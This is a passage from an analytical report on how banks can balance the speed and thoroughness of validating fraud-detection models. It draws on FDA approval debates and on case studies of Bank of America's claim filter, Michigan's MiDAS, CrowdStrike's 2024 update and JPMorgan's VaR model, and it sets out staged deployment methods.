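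This objection is weaker for models that a bank builds itself. A fraud team gains little by submitting a useless model, since it will have to explain the losses. A supplier is more like the drug company, because it collects its fee whether or not the model works well. A bank that relaxes its standards for urgent models should therefore expect suppliers to submit more weak products, which will take up reviewers' time.

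Doctors have objected on different grounds. *Should we accept higher p values than 0.05 for new cancer drugs?* (Kemp and Prasad, 2017), a reply to a companion paper on cancer trials, argues that cancer drug approvals already tolerate a great deal of uncertainty that the type I limit doesn't measure. About a third of cancer drugs won approval without a randomised trial, and two-thirds on indirect measures such as tumour shrinkage. The limit describes the real chance of error only if the study is unbiased. Similarly, if a bank relaxes its approval standard for a fraud model that looks excellent on incomplete labels, it adds a measured risk of error to the unmeasured risk from the missing labels.

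Relyvrio, a drug for the fatal nerve disease ALS, is an example of a false approval. The FDA approved it in September 2022. A 48-week trial later found no benefit, and the maker stopped marketing it in October 2024, according to the FDA's *Withdrawal of Approval of New Drug Application for RELYVRIO* (2025). The ALS Association's *Statement Relyvrio Clinical Trial Results* defends its push for early approval by pointing to promising mid-stage results. That is reasonable, since accepting more doubt for fatal diseases means sometimes approving drugs that don't work. But patients could buy an ineffective drug for about two years, whereas a bank can usually withdraw a bad model much faster.

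The FDA has loosened its requirements, but not in the way the economists proposed. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026), the FDA commissioner and the same Vinay Prasad, by then a senior FDA official, made one main trial plus confirmatory evidence the default. The law had allowed this since 1997, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials criticised how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The FDA has also published draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which the economists used. But the first design approach in the draft is to calibrate a trial to its type I error rate, according to the commentary *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026). A trial designed that way can still use the same error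 limit for a fatal disease as for a mild one.

### Who takes the blame for a slow review?

Critics of the FDA say its officials have a personal reason to be slow. If a harmful drug reaches the market, the victims can be identified and newspapers report their deaths, but nobody can tell which patients a good drug would have saved had it arrived sooner. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), from the free-market group FEE, calls these patients an "invisible graveyard". *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, from another advocacy site, concedes that AIDS patients were an exception. They were organised and vocal, and officials did take some blame for withholding drugs from them.

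The research suggests the exception is fairly broad. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) found only 15 empirical studies on the subject, eight of them from two research programmes. In one, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that drugs got faster reviews when the disease had wealthy patient groups and more media coverage. Drug companies also push for speed, and since 1992 they have helped pay the FDA's reviewers, as ProPublica's *FDA Repays Industry by Rushing Risky Drugs to Market* describes.

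Studies of the FDA's expert advisers give mixed results on whether the agency is too cautious. In one covering 2010 to 2015, when the agency and its advisers disagreed, the FDA had usually turned down a product they supported. In another, covering 2010 to 2021, the FDA approved drugs more often than its advisers recommended. Officials seem to respond to whichever error people are complaining about.

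Unlike the FDA, a bank pays for much of the fraud it fails to stop. Those losses appear in its accounts every month, and the head of card fraud has to explain them. The bank as a whole therefore has good reason to want a quick review.

The validator's incentives are different, because banks keep validators independent of the business. If a validator approves a model that then blocks thousands of honest customers, an investigation will trace the approval back to the validator. If the validator takes three extra months, the resulting fraud losses appear in the fraud team's results, mixed with losses that no model would have stopped. So individual reviewers inside the bank are probably still blamed more for bad approvals than for delay. How much this matters depends on who approves the model. An executive who answers for both fraud losses and model failures has reason to limit both, but a risk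 committee that answers only for model failures will lean towards delay.

This problem should be worse for money-laundering models than for fraud models. The bank loses little when a launderer succeeds, so the business side has less reason to press for speed. Large fines for neglect are a reason to move faster, but they arrive years later. If blame is an important cause of delay, banks should take longer to approve money-laundering models than fraud models of similar complexity. A bank could check this against its own records, though it would have to allow for the shortage of confirmed laundering cases, which also slows reviews.

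Making validators answerable for fraud losses would be a poor solution because it would give them the same reason as the fraud team to overlook a model's faults. Deadlines have problems too. Forrest and colleagues describe a study by Carpenter and others, which found that FDA approvals clustered just before the agency's deadlines and that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to need safety warnings or withdrawal later. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter describes a mathematical model in which doubling the penalty for a missed deadline could quadruple the errors, or worse.

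Hiring more reviewers may be a safer way to save time. Another of Carpenter's studies linked every 100 additional FDA staff to approvals 3.3 months faster. A bank could also show the approver the estimated cost of each further week of review, next to the list of unresolved findings. For the hypothetical bank on day 30, that week would cost about $1.2 million if the model has been ageing since it was built, or about $100,000 if it ages only in use. The approver could then decide whether knowing why the model flags people who move house is worth another week.

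## What has gone wrong when protective systems were rushed into use?

Whether another week of review is worth the delay depends partly on how much damage a faulty system can do. Official investigations and companies' own reports describe four such failures in detail. Three involve systems meant to stop fraud or cyberattacks. The fourth involves a JPMorgan model that measured trading risk and did not defend against attackers, but its hurried approval is unusually well documented.

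### Bank of America's claim filter

In 2020 Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 states on prepaid debit cards. The pandemic brought millions of new claimants and also attracted criminals. Some stole from legitimate cardholders. Others obtained benefits by fraud and then reported fake thefts to collect refunds as well, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*.

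A US bank has to investigate when a customer reports an unauthorised withdrawal. Until late September 2020, Bank of America's staff might compare the place of the withdrawal with the customer's home, look at footage from the cash machine, or call the customer. Reports of theft surged over the summer. On 28 September, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), the bank started running every report through an automated filter with three indicators. If a report met any of them, the bank rejected it without further investigation and froze the account. The customer could then no longer spend the benefits on the card or receive new ones.

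The first indicator applied to any reported theft in which someone had used the card's PIN, so the bank automatically rejected every claim about a cash-machine withdrawal, according to a class-action ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California (2025). This blocked honest claims as well as false ones. Honest claims were quite likely because the benefit cards had only a magnetic stripe, which thieves can copy. The bank had been putting chips on its other debit cards since 2014, but its contract with California didn't provide for chips on the benefit cards.

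Between September 2020 and June 2021, the filter wrongly rejected about 188,000 claims. The bank also applied it to claims that staff had already investigated and paid, and in California it took back the money on more than 11,000 of them. Some customers went months without benefits, and the CFPB says the consequences included evictions, foreclosures and car repossessions. One Californian, Candace Koole, discovered in December 2020 that thieves had withdrawn $8,760 from her account. The bank rejected her claim within one business day and froze her account for 77 days. She had already sued by the time it refunded her, after 96 days.

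The bank built the filter in late summer and approved it in late September, so it had at most a few weeks for testing. It also had some warning, as it had acknowledged in an internal presentation in September that finding fraud would require a detailed review of the account, which the number of claims made "unmanageable". The OCC (2022) found weaknesses in the programme's risk management and internal controls.

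Ordinary validation would almost certainly have caught the fault, because the bank's staff had already spent months investigating claims by hand. A validator could have run the filter on a few hundred of those claims and counted how often its results differed from the investigators' findings. Instead, the bank ran the filter on customers' live accounts, and when the results contradicted the investigators' findings more than 11,000 times, it accepted the filter's results. Some of those investigators may have believed a false claim, but disagreement on that scale should have stopped the release. If the wrong rejections were spread evenly over the period, a two-week delay for testing would have prevented about 10,000 of them.

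A better filter would still have made mistakes, and customers had almost no way to get them corrected. In California, the bank sent people with frozen accounts to the state's benefits agency to prove who they were, but the agency was then resolving about 1% of the calls it received. The bank was in contact with the agency at least weekly that summer but didn't tell it about the plan to freeze accounts. Until March 2021, the bank made exceptions only for people whose complaints reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer or the press. Then it replaced the freezes with blocks that customers could lift by proving their identity to the bank, which it could have done from the start with the same crude filter.

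The CFPB fined Bank of America $100 million and the OCC fined it $125 million, and the bank also had to compensate customers. The fines alone total $225 million, more than the roughly $190 million at which a 30-day review paid for itself in the worked example. The bank neither admitted nor denied the CFPB's findings. In June 2021, a federal court barred it from using the filter's results on Californians' claims (*Yick v. Bank of America*, 2021). *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026) reports that the OCC lifted its order five years later.

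A class action against Bank of America on behalf of more than 100,000 Californians continues. In August 2026 the judge allowed its main claims to go to trial, including whether the bank acted with malice, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in Altshuler Berzon's *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (2026). American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims* reports that the bank says it has already compensated everyone in full.

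### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's system was not rushed in the same sense. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began developing the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2011 and put it into use in October 2013. But the agency skipped checking whether people accused of fraud through the system had committed it.

MiDAS compared benefit claims with wages reported by employers. People claimed benefits by the week, but employers reported wages by the quarter, so the system divided each quarter's wages evenly across its weeks. The federal court opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst* calls this method "income-spreading". Suppose a waiter earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other nine. Income-spreading assigns the waiter $400 in wages for each of the 13 weeks, so the waiter appears to have hidden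 nine weeks of earnings even though the claim was honest.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. Failing to return it or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The system collected the money by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Penalties could reach four times the original amount. In many cases, no employee looked at the file before the state accused the claimant of fraud.

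The agency stopped these fully automatic findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. The results appear in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

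About 44,000 accusations of fraud were unfounded, and the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. News reports often give a higher error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the agency had checked 22,427 of about 53,600 cases (Associated Press, 2017).

A reversal didn't always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. The agency said that most of the people it cleared had been overpaid but hadn't intended to commit fraud. An earlier release differs somewhat. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers only cases that staff had handled, and attributes 72% of reversals to income-spreading. Those staff had evidently relied on the same averaged wages as the computer, and a human check does little good if it starts from the same wrong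 number.

Validation would have caught this quickly. With 85% of the computer's findings wrong, a random sample of 20 should contain about 17 errors. A reviewer would have had to ask employers for weekly pay records, and the agency says employers are often slow to provide these, but a few replies would have revealed the problem.

Some people inside the agency saw the problem. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran its policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the decision trees that produced the fraud findings, and that his advice "went unheeded". According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the record doesn't show which director he told. Government Technology reported that agency records suggest officials should have known about problems with the system's data more than a year before August 2015. The director ended the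 automatic findings after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. In November 2015, the U.S. Department of Labor formally concluded that the practice had violated federal rules.

The results of appeals were also a warning. Judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, according to a state audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The later review covered people who had not appealed and still reversed 85% of the computer's findings, so the appeals were a fairly accurate guide to the error rate, even though people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

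An appeal process protects people only if they know what they are accused of. The federal court found that the forms MiDAS sent were too vague to tell people that the agency suspected them of fraud. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that a second state audit also called for better explanations. The two supervisors still facing claims nevertheless won in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) held that the remaining plaintiffs hadn't shown a violation of clearly established law, which is a separate question from whether the findings were accurate.

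### CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and watches for intruders. Part of the program, called the sensor, runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike updates the sensor fairly slowly, but it can send out new detection rules in small files at any time to protect customers against a new attack technique within hours.

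In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a category of rules for attacks that misuse one of the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch in this category. The category's definition listed 21 input fields that a rule could examine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

The mismatch did no harm for months because the rules that CrowdStrike used in testing, and the first ones it released, all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to look for one there. One of two rules released on 19 July specified a value. When the sensor tried to read a 21st input from a list of 20, it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

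Several checks could have stopped the file. The software that validated new rules compared them with the definition, which had 21 fields, and so found nothing wrong. The sensor did not check whether it was reading past the end of the list. CrowdStrike had tested the new category, but only with a wildcard in the 21st field, and it relied on those tests and the validator instead of running the July rules on a real machine. If engineers had installed the file on a single Windows computer, that computer would almost certainly have crashed.

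CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download a correction, so staff had to delete the file by hand on each one. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost service, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft.

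The failure was so large because CrowdStrike sent the file to everyone at once. Customers could run an older version of the sensor while others found the bugs in a new one, but they could not do the same with rule files. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the machines it eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed. The company has since started releasing these files in stages.

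The case is relevant to how banks define a material change to a model. CrowdStrike treated new rules as routine content that needed less caution than new software, much as a bank might exempt nightly retraining from review. That is usually sensible, but the July rules were the first to use a particular part of the code. A small change like that can be riskier than a large one that stays within what engineers have already tested.

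### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

In early 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, held a very large portfolio of credit derivatives. The "London Whale" trades, as they became known, eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. One control on such a portfolio is value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much it could lose in a day. JPMorgan's reported VaR was the loss it expected to exceed on only about one day in 20.

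In January 2012 the office went over its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit for four days in a row. Senior executives temporarily raised the bank's limit while the office waited for approval of a new model that would produce lower figures. The new model, approved at the end of the month, cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

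The bank's own inquiry, published in 2013 as the *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses*, describes a weak review. The model's developer had never built a VaR model before. The calculation ran through a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied and pasted data from one to the next. Reviewers recognised that this invited errors but approved the model on the understanding that the investment office would automate the process, which it never did. The back-testing covered only some of the trading days in a two-month period. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the investment office had hurried the reviewers and made them more willing to overlook these problems.

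One of the spreadsheets contained a simple mistake. To measure how much a rate had changed, it was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum:

intended: (new − old) ÷ ((new + old) / 2)

actual: (new − old) ÷ (new + old)

The spreadsheet always gave half the correct relative change. If a rate rose from 1.0% to 1.2%, it would give about 9% instead of 18%. The task force concluded that the error probably halved the measured volatility, which lowered the VaR. In May the bank went back to the old model, which put the office's average VaR for the first quarter at $129 million instead of $67 million.

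Validators normally rebuild a calculation from the same inputs, and doing so here would have exposed the mistake. Finding it might not have prevented the losses, because managers might have ignored the warning from a correct VaR figure. The Senate report counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, and managers responded to many of them by ignoring the breach or raising the limit.

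The office rushed the model into use because it produced a lower number, not because of an outside threat. If the head of card fraud asks for an urgent exception, the approver should ask whether attacks have increased or whether someone only needs this quarter's figures to improve.

### Which safeguard was missing?

The table gives a judgement of what would have found each fault and how long that would have taken. The last column shows the time from the system's release until the organisation stopped using the faulty part.

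| Case | Check that would probably have found the fault | Time for the check | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Run the filter on a few hundred claims that staff had already investigated | Days | 8 months |
| Michigan | Compare a random sample of fraud findings with weekly pay records | Weeks | 22 months |
| CrowdStrike | Install the file on a test machine | Under an hour | 78 minutes |
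| JPMorgan | Rebuild the calculation independently | A week or two | About 3 months |

None of these checks would have taken close to nine months, which supports a short, well-chosen review much more than a long one. Only JPMorgan's model needed a more demanding review before approval. Even there, the reviewers had already noticed the spreadsheets and needed the authority to refuse approval more than extra time.

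At Bank of America and in Michigan, a working appeals process would have prevented much of the harm even if the initial check had failed. Both treated suspicion as a finding and took people's money before hearing their side. The CFPB's 2022 order forbade Bank of America from freezing a benefit card, or rejecting a report of theft on one, solely because an automated filter flagged it. The OCC's order, which it has since lifted, required better complaint handling across the whole bank, according to Reg Report's *Actions BofA must take over botching of unemployment benefits card program detailed* (2022). Complaints can also help a bank monitor its filter. A bank that counted how often it reversed the filter's decisions on appeal could have seen the fault within weeks, provided that customers could get through on the phone. In late 2020, they waited more than an hour on average to reach someone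 who could take a claim.

Monitoring would have done little for CrowdStrike's customers. The company quickly noticed the crashes and withdrew the file, but millions of machines had already failed. Fast detection helps only if the damage is still small or easy to reverse when the problem is found, so an update that reaches every machine within minutes needs a limited release first. A limited release would have helped less with MiDAS, because a trial in a single county would have shown the same error rate as the whole state only if someone had checked the findings.

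Of the four systems, only JPMorgan's was clearly a model under the 2026 US guidance. Bank of America's first indicator was a fixed rule, MiDAS used decision trees and an average, and CrowdStrike's file was a list of patterns to match. The guidance would not have applied directly to a state agency or a software company anyway. But a fixed rule that can freeze an account still needs at least a quick test on past cases, even if it doesn't count as a model.

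### Losses that nobody investigates

These cases can't help to estimate the share of rushed systems that have a serious defect, which was 5% in the worked example. They are known because they failed badly enough for regulators, auditors or legislators to reconstruct what happened, whereas an urgent fraud rule that works gets no such investigation. The cases are more useful for estimating how much harm a defect does.

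These cases also make validation look easier than it is. Once an investigator has found that a spreadsheet divides by the wrong number, it is obvious which test would have caught the error. These were also gross errors, and a subtler defect, such as one that harms only people who have just moved house, might survive both a short review and a long one without leading to a public inquiry.

Losses from delaying a protective system leave much less of a public record than harm from rushing one. Bank of America faced a real wave of fraud in the summer of 2020, and if it had spent another month testing, it would have paid some false claims that the filter stopped. A customer who loses a refund can complain and sue, but a false claim that the bank pays looks like an honest one in its books.

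Auditors sometimes count the fraud that a public agency misses. The Michigan agency that had wrongly accused so many people later paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, according to a state audit covered in Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). But that total doesn't show how much money was lost while a better system waited for approval. For banks, even a count like this is rarely public.

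A bank could produce the missing figure itself. Once a delayed fraud model is in use, the bank can run it on the payments made during the wait and count the confirmed thefts that the old model missed and the new one would have flagged. The count would slightly overstate the loss, because thieves would have adapted to the new model had it been running, but the approver could still compare it with the cost of a failure like Bank of America's.

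## How can a model be put to use before its review is finished?

The checks that would have caught most of those failures take days or weeks, while a full review can take months. After those checks and before the review is finished, a bank can put the new model to limited use and expand that use as evidence comes in. The bank can run the model on payments without acting on its scores, use it to advise an analyst, apply it to a small share of live payments, or release it under a provisional approval.

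At the hypothetical bank, the new fraud model in full use would save about $200,000 a day. It would stop 150 more thefts a day but wrongly flag 2,000 more genuine payments.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a model runs on live data but its output affects no decision. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection software to banks, offers a version in which a "challenger" model and the current model both score each payment for a set period. The bank receives both scores but acts only on the current model's, and later checks both against confirmed thefts.

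A shadow run shows the bank whether live inputs arrive on time, whether the model is fast enough, and how many alerts it would produce on an ordinary Monday. Tests on stored data can't show this, and the bank learns it before the model can decline anyone's card.

BioCatch calls shadow mode a low-risk testing ground, which is true for honest customers. But on the figures above, the hypothetical bank would let through about 150 more thefts a day than if it acted on the new scores, and a customer who lost money that way could reasonably ask why the bank ignored its own warning. A day in shadow mode lets through as many thefts as a day in the reviewers' queue, so a bank should start the shadow run as soon as the model works and continue it during validation. Starting it only after validation would add to the delay.

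If the current model blocks a payment during a shadow run that the new one would have approved, the bank may never learn which model was right. The run also can't show how thieves would react to the new model, because they are still dealing with the old one. A large bank needs only a few days of payments to compare the models, but it must then wait for customers to report the thefts that both missed. After that, it learns little from a longer shadow run.

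### Advice to an analyst

A bank can next show the model's output to analysts and leave the decision to them. Jagtiani and colleagues describe a hypothetical pilot at a regional bank with 800 fraud alerts a day. An AI tool summarises each case and recommends escalating or closing it, which cuts the average handling time from 15 minutes to nine and saves 80 hours of work a day. Every week, managers track the share of cases escalated, the time to a decision, and the number of real frauds the tool recommended closing.

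The pilot starts with a stop condition. If the tool hasn't improved on the bank's earlier results within four weeks, it switches to read-only and the analysts go back to their old process. When it does badly on international wires, the bank limits it to domestic payments while the developers retrain it. These rules are sensible, but the pilot's benefits are assumptions. The article claims that such a tool halves the number of alerts needing manual review, but it cites a software company's post about reducing security logs, which is a different task.

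The main harm comes from analysts following wrong advice. In Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), a survey of 230 US banking professionals, 34% named automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's output, as the human factor that most threatened their AI safety. It was the most common answer. A bank can measure this bias by mixing old cases with known outcomes into analysts' work and attaching deliberately wrong recommendations to them. If analysts usually follow the wrong advice, the tool is in effect making the decisions, and the bank should review it on that basis.

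Analysts' time also limits this method. The new fraud model would flag 2,150 more payments a day than the old one (150 thefts and 2,000 genuine payments). Checking them at 15 minutes each would take about 540 hours a day, the work of 67 people. The bank could send analysts only the payments with the highest scores, which would stop some of the extra thefts while keeping the workload manageable.

### A small share of live payments

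In a staged deployment, the new model makes real decisions for a few customers, and the bank widens its use in steps. This is the first method that tests how customers respond when the model blocks their payments, and whether the phone lines can handle the calls. It also limits the damage from a major fault like the one in CrowdStrike's update. The bank should randomly assign customers, rather than individual payments, to the new model, so that nobody's card works under one model and fails under the other on the same day.

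A trial has to run long enough to distinguish a real difference from luck. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). To compare two rates p₁ and p₂, each group then needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 follow from the 5% and the 80%. Suppose 5 payments in 10,000 are fraudulent, and the trial covers 1% of a million daily payments, or 10,000 a day.

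| Change to detect | Needed in each group | Time to collect | Wait for outcomes |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| False positives rise from 0.2% to 0.4% | 11,700 payments | 28 hours | Hours or days, while analysts check the flags |
| Share of fraud caught rises from 70% to 80% | 290 frauds, or 580,000 payments | 58 days | Up to two months of label delay |

The bank will therefore see harm to honest customers on the second day but may not know for four months whether the model catches more fraud. Until then, most of the results will be bad news, and a nervous manager could easily abandon a good model in the first week. The bank should decide beforehand how many extra false positives it expects and will accept. If tests on past payments predicted a rate of 0.4%, 0.4% in the trial is no reason to stop, but 0.6% might be.

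Checking the results repeatedly creates a similar problem. A bank that applies the 5% test at ten evenly spaced points in a trial has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, so a rule that can stop the trial on any day needs a stricter threshold.

One way to shorten the wait is for the bank to compare its trial group with all its other customers, rather than with a group of equal size as the table assumes. It then needs only about 130 frauds in the trial group, which takes 25 days. The hypothetical bank would need even less time, because it has twice as much fraud and expects a larger improvement, from 60% to 75%.

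A shadow run needs fewer frauds than a live trial because both models score the same payments. Suppose 15% of all frauds are caught only by the new model and 5% only by the old one. About 155 frauds would be enough to show the difference, and a bank with a million payments a day collects that many in a few hours. Nearly all the remaining wait is for those payments to be labelled as fraud. A live trial is therefore best used to find out how people react, while the shadow run measures detection.

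A large random trial can also avoid the label delay. Both groups should face the same amount of fraud, so the bank can compare how many confirmed thefts each model stops without waiting for reports of the thefts it missed. This requires many more payments, about 2.4 million in each group, which would take 24 days to collect with 10% of traffic on the new model.

All these figures are minimums because one thief often makes several payments, which provide less information than the same number of independent cases.

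At 1% of traffic, the hypothetical bank wrongly flags only 20 more customers a day, but it also gives up 99% of the model's savings, or $198,000 a day. The bank would do better to run the model at 1% for two or three days, long enough to catch a major fault, and then move to 10% or more while it waits for the labels.

Some regulators now help firms run live trials. In October 2025, the FCA, which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, started working with the first group of firms in its AI Live Testing scheme. Firms test AI in real conditions with guidance from the FCA and Advai, a technical partner. Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's data science unit, presents the scheme as a way past "POC paralysis", in which projects never get beyond a proof of concept.

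The first group's uses included debt resolution, financial advice and complaints handling, according to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*. The second group is more relevant to defensive AI. Its eight firms include Barclays and UBS, and their tests include money-laundering detection and identity checks, according to Jones (2026) in *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*. These firms began in April 2026 and are due to finish by the end of the year. The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, so nobody can yet say whether the scheme makes approval faster or safer. The evaluation will probably consist of case studies, because so few firms are testing such different tools, but these would still be useful to a bank designing its own trial.

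### Provisional approval

A provisional approval lets a model do all or most of its job before validation is complete. US guidance permits this when the need is urgent and suitable controls are in place. Of the methods for early use, this one recovers the most savings but also exposes the most customers to a model that is not fully validated, so its limits matter most.

Limits on a model's early use should address the specific problem the review has not yet resolved. At the hypothetical bank, no one has yet explained why the new model flags people who have just moved house. Suppose recent movers make 2% of payments but account for half of the 2,000 extra false flags. If the bank keeps those customers on the old model, it avoids 1,000 of the false flags. If thefts were no more common among movers than among other customers, the bank would also lose 2% of the benefit, or three of the 150 extra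 thefts stopped each day. The loss is probably larger, because thieves who take over an account often change the address. The bank can get the actual figure from the shadow run.

The bank can also limit what the model may do. For example, it could let the model hold a payment but not freeze an account, or act alone only on payments below a set amount. Jagtiani and colleagues suggest similar measures for an underperforming model: keeping it advisory, capping its risk scores, requiring a human check, or setting a fixed date for retraining and revalidation. A limit on how many payments the model flags is also useful. If it suddenly flags three times as many as expected, software can return decisions to the old model within minutes, before anyone has worked out the cause.

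The approval should name an owner and an expiry date, because everyone involved has a reason to let it continue. The fraud team already has its model and gains nothing from further questions. The validators have a queue, and a model already in use looks less urgent than those still waiting. After reviewers approved its model, JPMorgan's investment office never automated its spreadsheets. In the worked example of review costs, about two in every hundred models still had a serious defect after the short review, so a bank that let 50 provisional approvals become permanent could expect to be running about one seriously defective model without knowing it.

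However, if a model is saving $200,000 a day and its validation is unfinished on the expiry date, the committee will extend the date rather than switch the model off, and will probably extend it again. The date therefore puts little pressure on anyone to finish. A better rule makes delay uncomfortable without leaving customers unprotected. For example, each extension could need the signature of someone more senior, who sees the list of unfinished checks and the number of earlier extensions. Validators could also have to move overdue provisional models to the front of their queue. If a model's owner can't show that it still outperforms the old one, the old one should return automatically.

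### Changes approved in advance

All four methods concern a new model, but a fraud model also needs frequent retraining. A reviewer can save time by approving a range of future changes in advance, together with the tests each must pass. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes this approach for medical devices that contain AI. The agency reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each.

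The plan has three parts. The first describes each intended change, including whether the device will update automatically. The second is a protocol for handling data, retraining, testing and release, with pass marks set in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. A change outside the plan, or one that fails its tests, falls under the ordinary rules and usually needs a new submission.

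In a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials used the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to work faster, as long as it still finds enough cancers and raises few enough false alarms. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate can go straight into use. The manufacturer also wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, but the plan doesn't mention that change, so the FDA must review it.

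*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease. The retrained version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and avoiding false alarms. The developers also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse for any subgroup of patients. They put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets.

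A comparable plan for the hypothetical bank might look like this, with invented limits.

| Change | What it must pass |
|---|---|
| Retrain on newer payments with the same inputs | Catches at least 95% of the stored thefts that the last fully reviewed version caught, and flags at most 0.6% of genuine payments overall and 1% in any customer group |
| Move the alert threshold | Stays within the same limits on last week's payments |
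| Add an input, such as typing speed | Not covered, so it needs a review |
| Use the model on business wire transfers | Not covered, so it needs a review |

Comparing each update with the last fully reviewed version guards against small changes adding up. This follows the FDA's approach, in which manufacturers compare each modified device with the unmodified one. The 1% group limit would catch the house-movers' problem if it came back after retraining.

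However, these plans permit only foreseeable changes, as *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out about a similar proposal for the EU. When thieves invent a method that the fraud model's current inputs can't reveal, the bank needs a new input, which the plan doesn't cover. A plan therefore speeds up routine retraining, but not the larger changes a bank may need most urgently.

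The tests also go out of date, because thieves change their methods to avoid detection. Lung disease doesn't adapt this way, so a fixed set of patients remains a fair test for a long time. Passing a test on stored thefts shows only that a fraud model still catches those thefts. The bank should add the newest confirmed cases to each test, though even these will be weeks old.

Finally, somebody has to choose the limits. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, note that US and EU rules for medical AI don't specify which measures should trigger an update or a rollback, or at what level. They propose an automatic procedure that gives each retrained model one of four results: approve, approve with conditions, send to a clinician for review, or reject. The procedure also raises a separate alarm if the model already in use is failing.

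In a demonstration on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, one retrained model found 70.2% of cases. A rate below 66% would have triggered a review by itself, but the procedure still sent the model for review because the original had found 72.3% and the allowed drop was only 1.5 percentage points. On another batch of data, the new model passed while the old one set off the alarm, which is a reason to switch sooner. In the most worrying case, a badly corrupted batch led the procedure to reject the new model and sound the alarm for the old one too. A bank in that position has no model it can trust and has to use something simpler.

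The separate alarm is a useful idea for banks because it lets them consider the danger of keeping the old model alongside the danger of adopting the new one. But the researchers designed several of the test batches to produce particular results, and their drift measure detects only changes in the inputs, so it would miss the concept drift that fraudsters cause.

Few device makers use these plans so far. Of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had one, according to a study covered in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The study found no clear reason for the low use. Use seems to be growing. The consultancy Innolitics counted plans for 10% of the AI devices cleared in 2025 (*2025 Year in Review*) and found them mentioned for 12 of 86 devices (14%) in the second quarter of 2026 (*Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and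 De Novos*, 2026).

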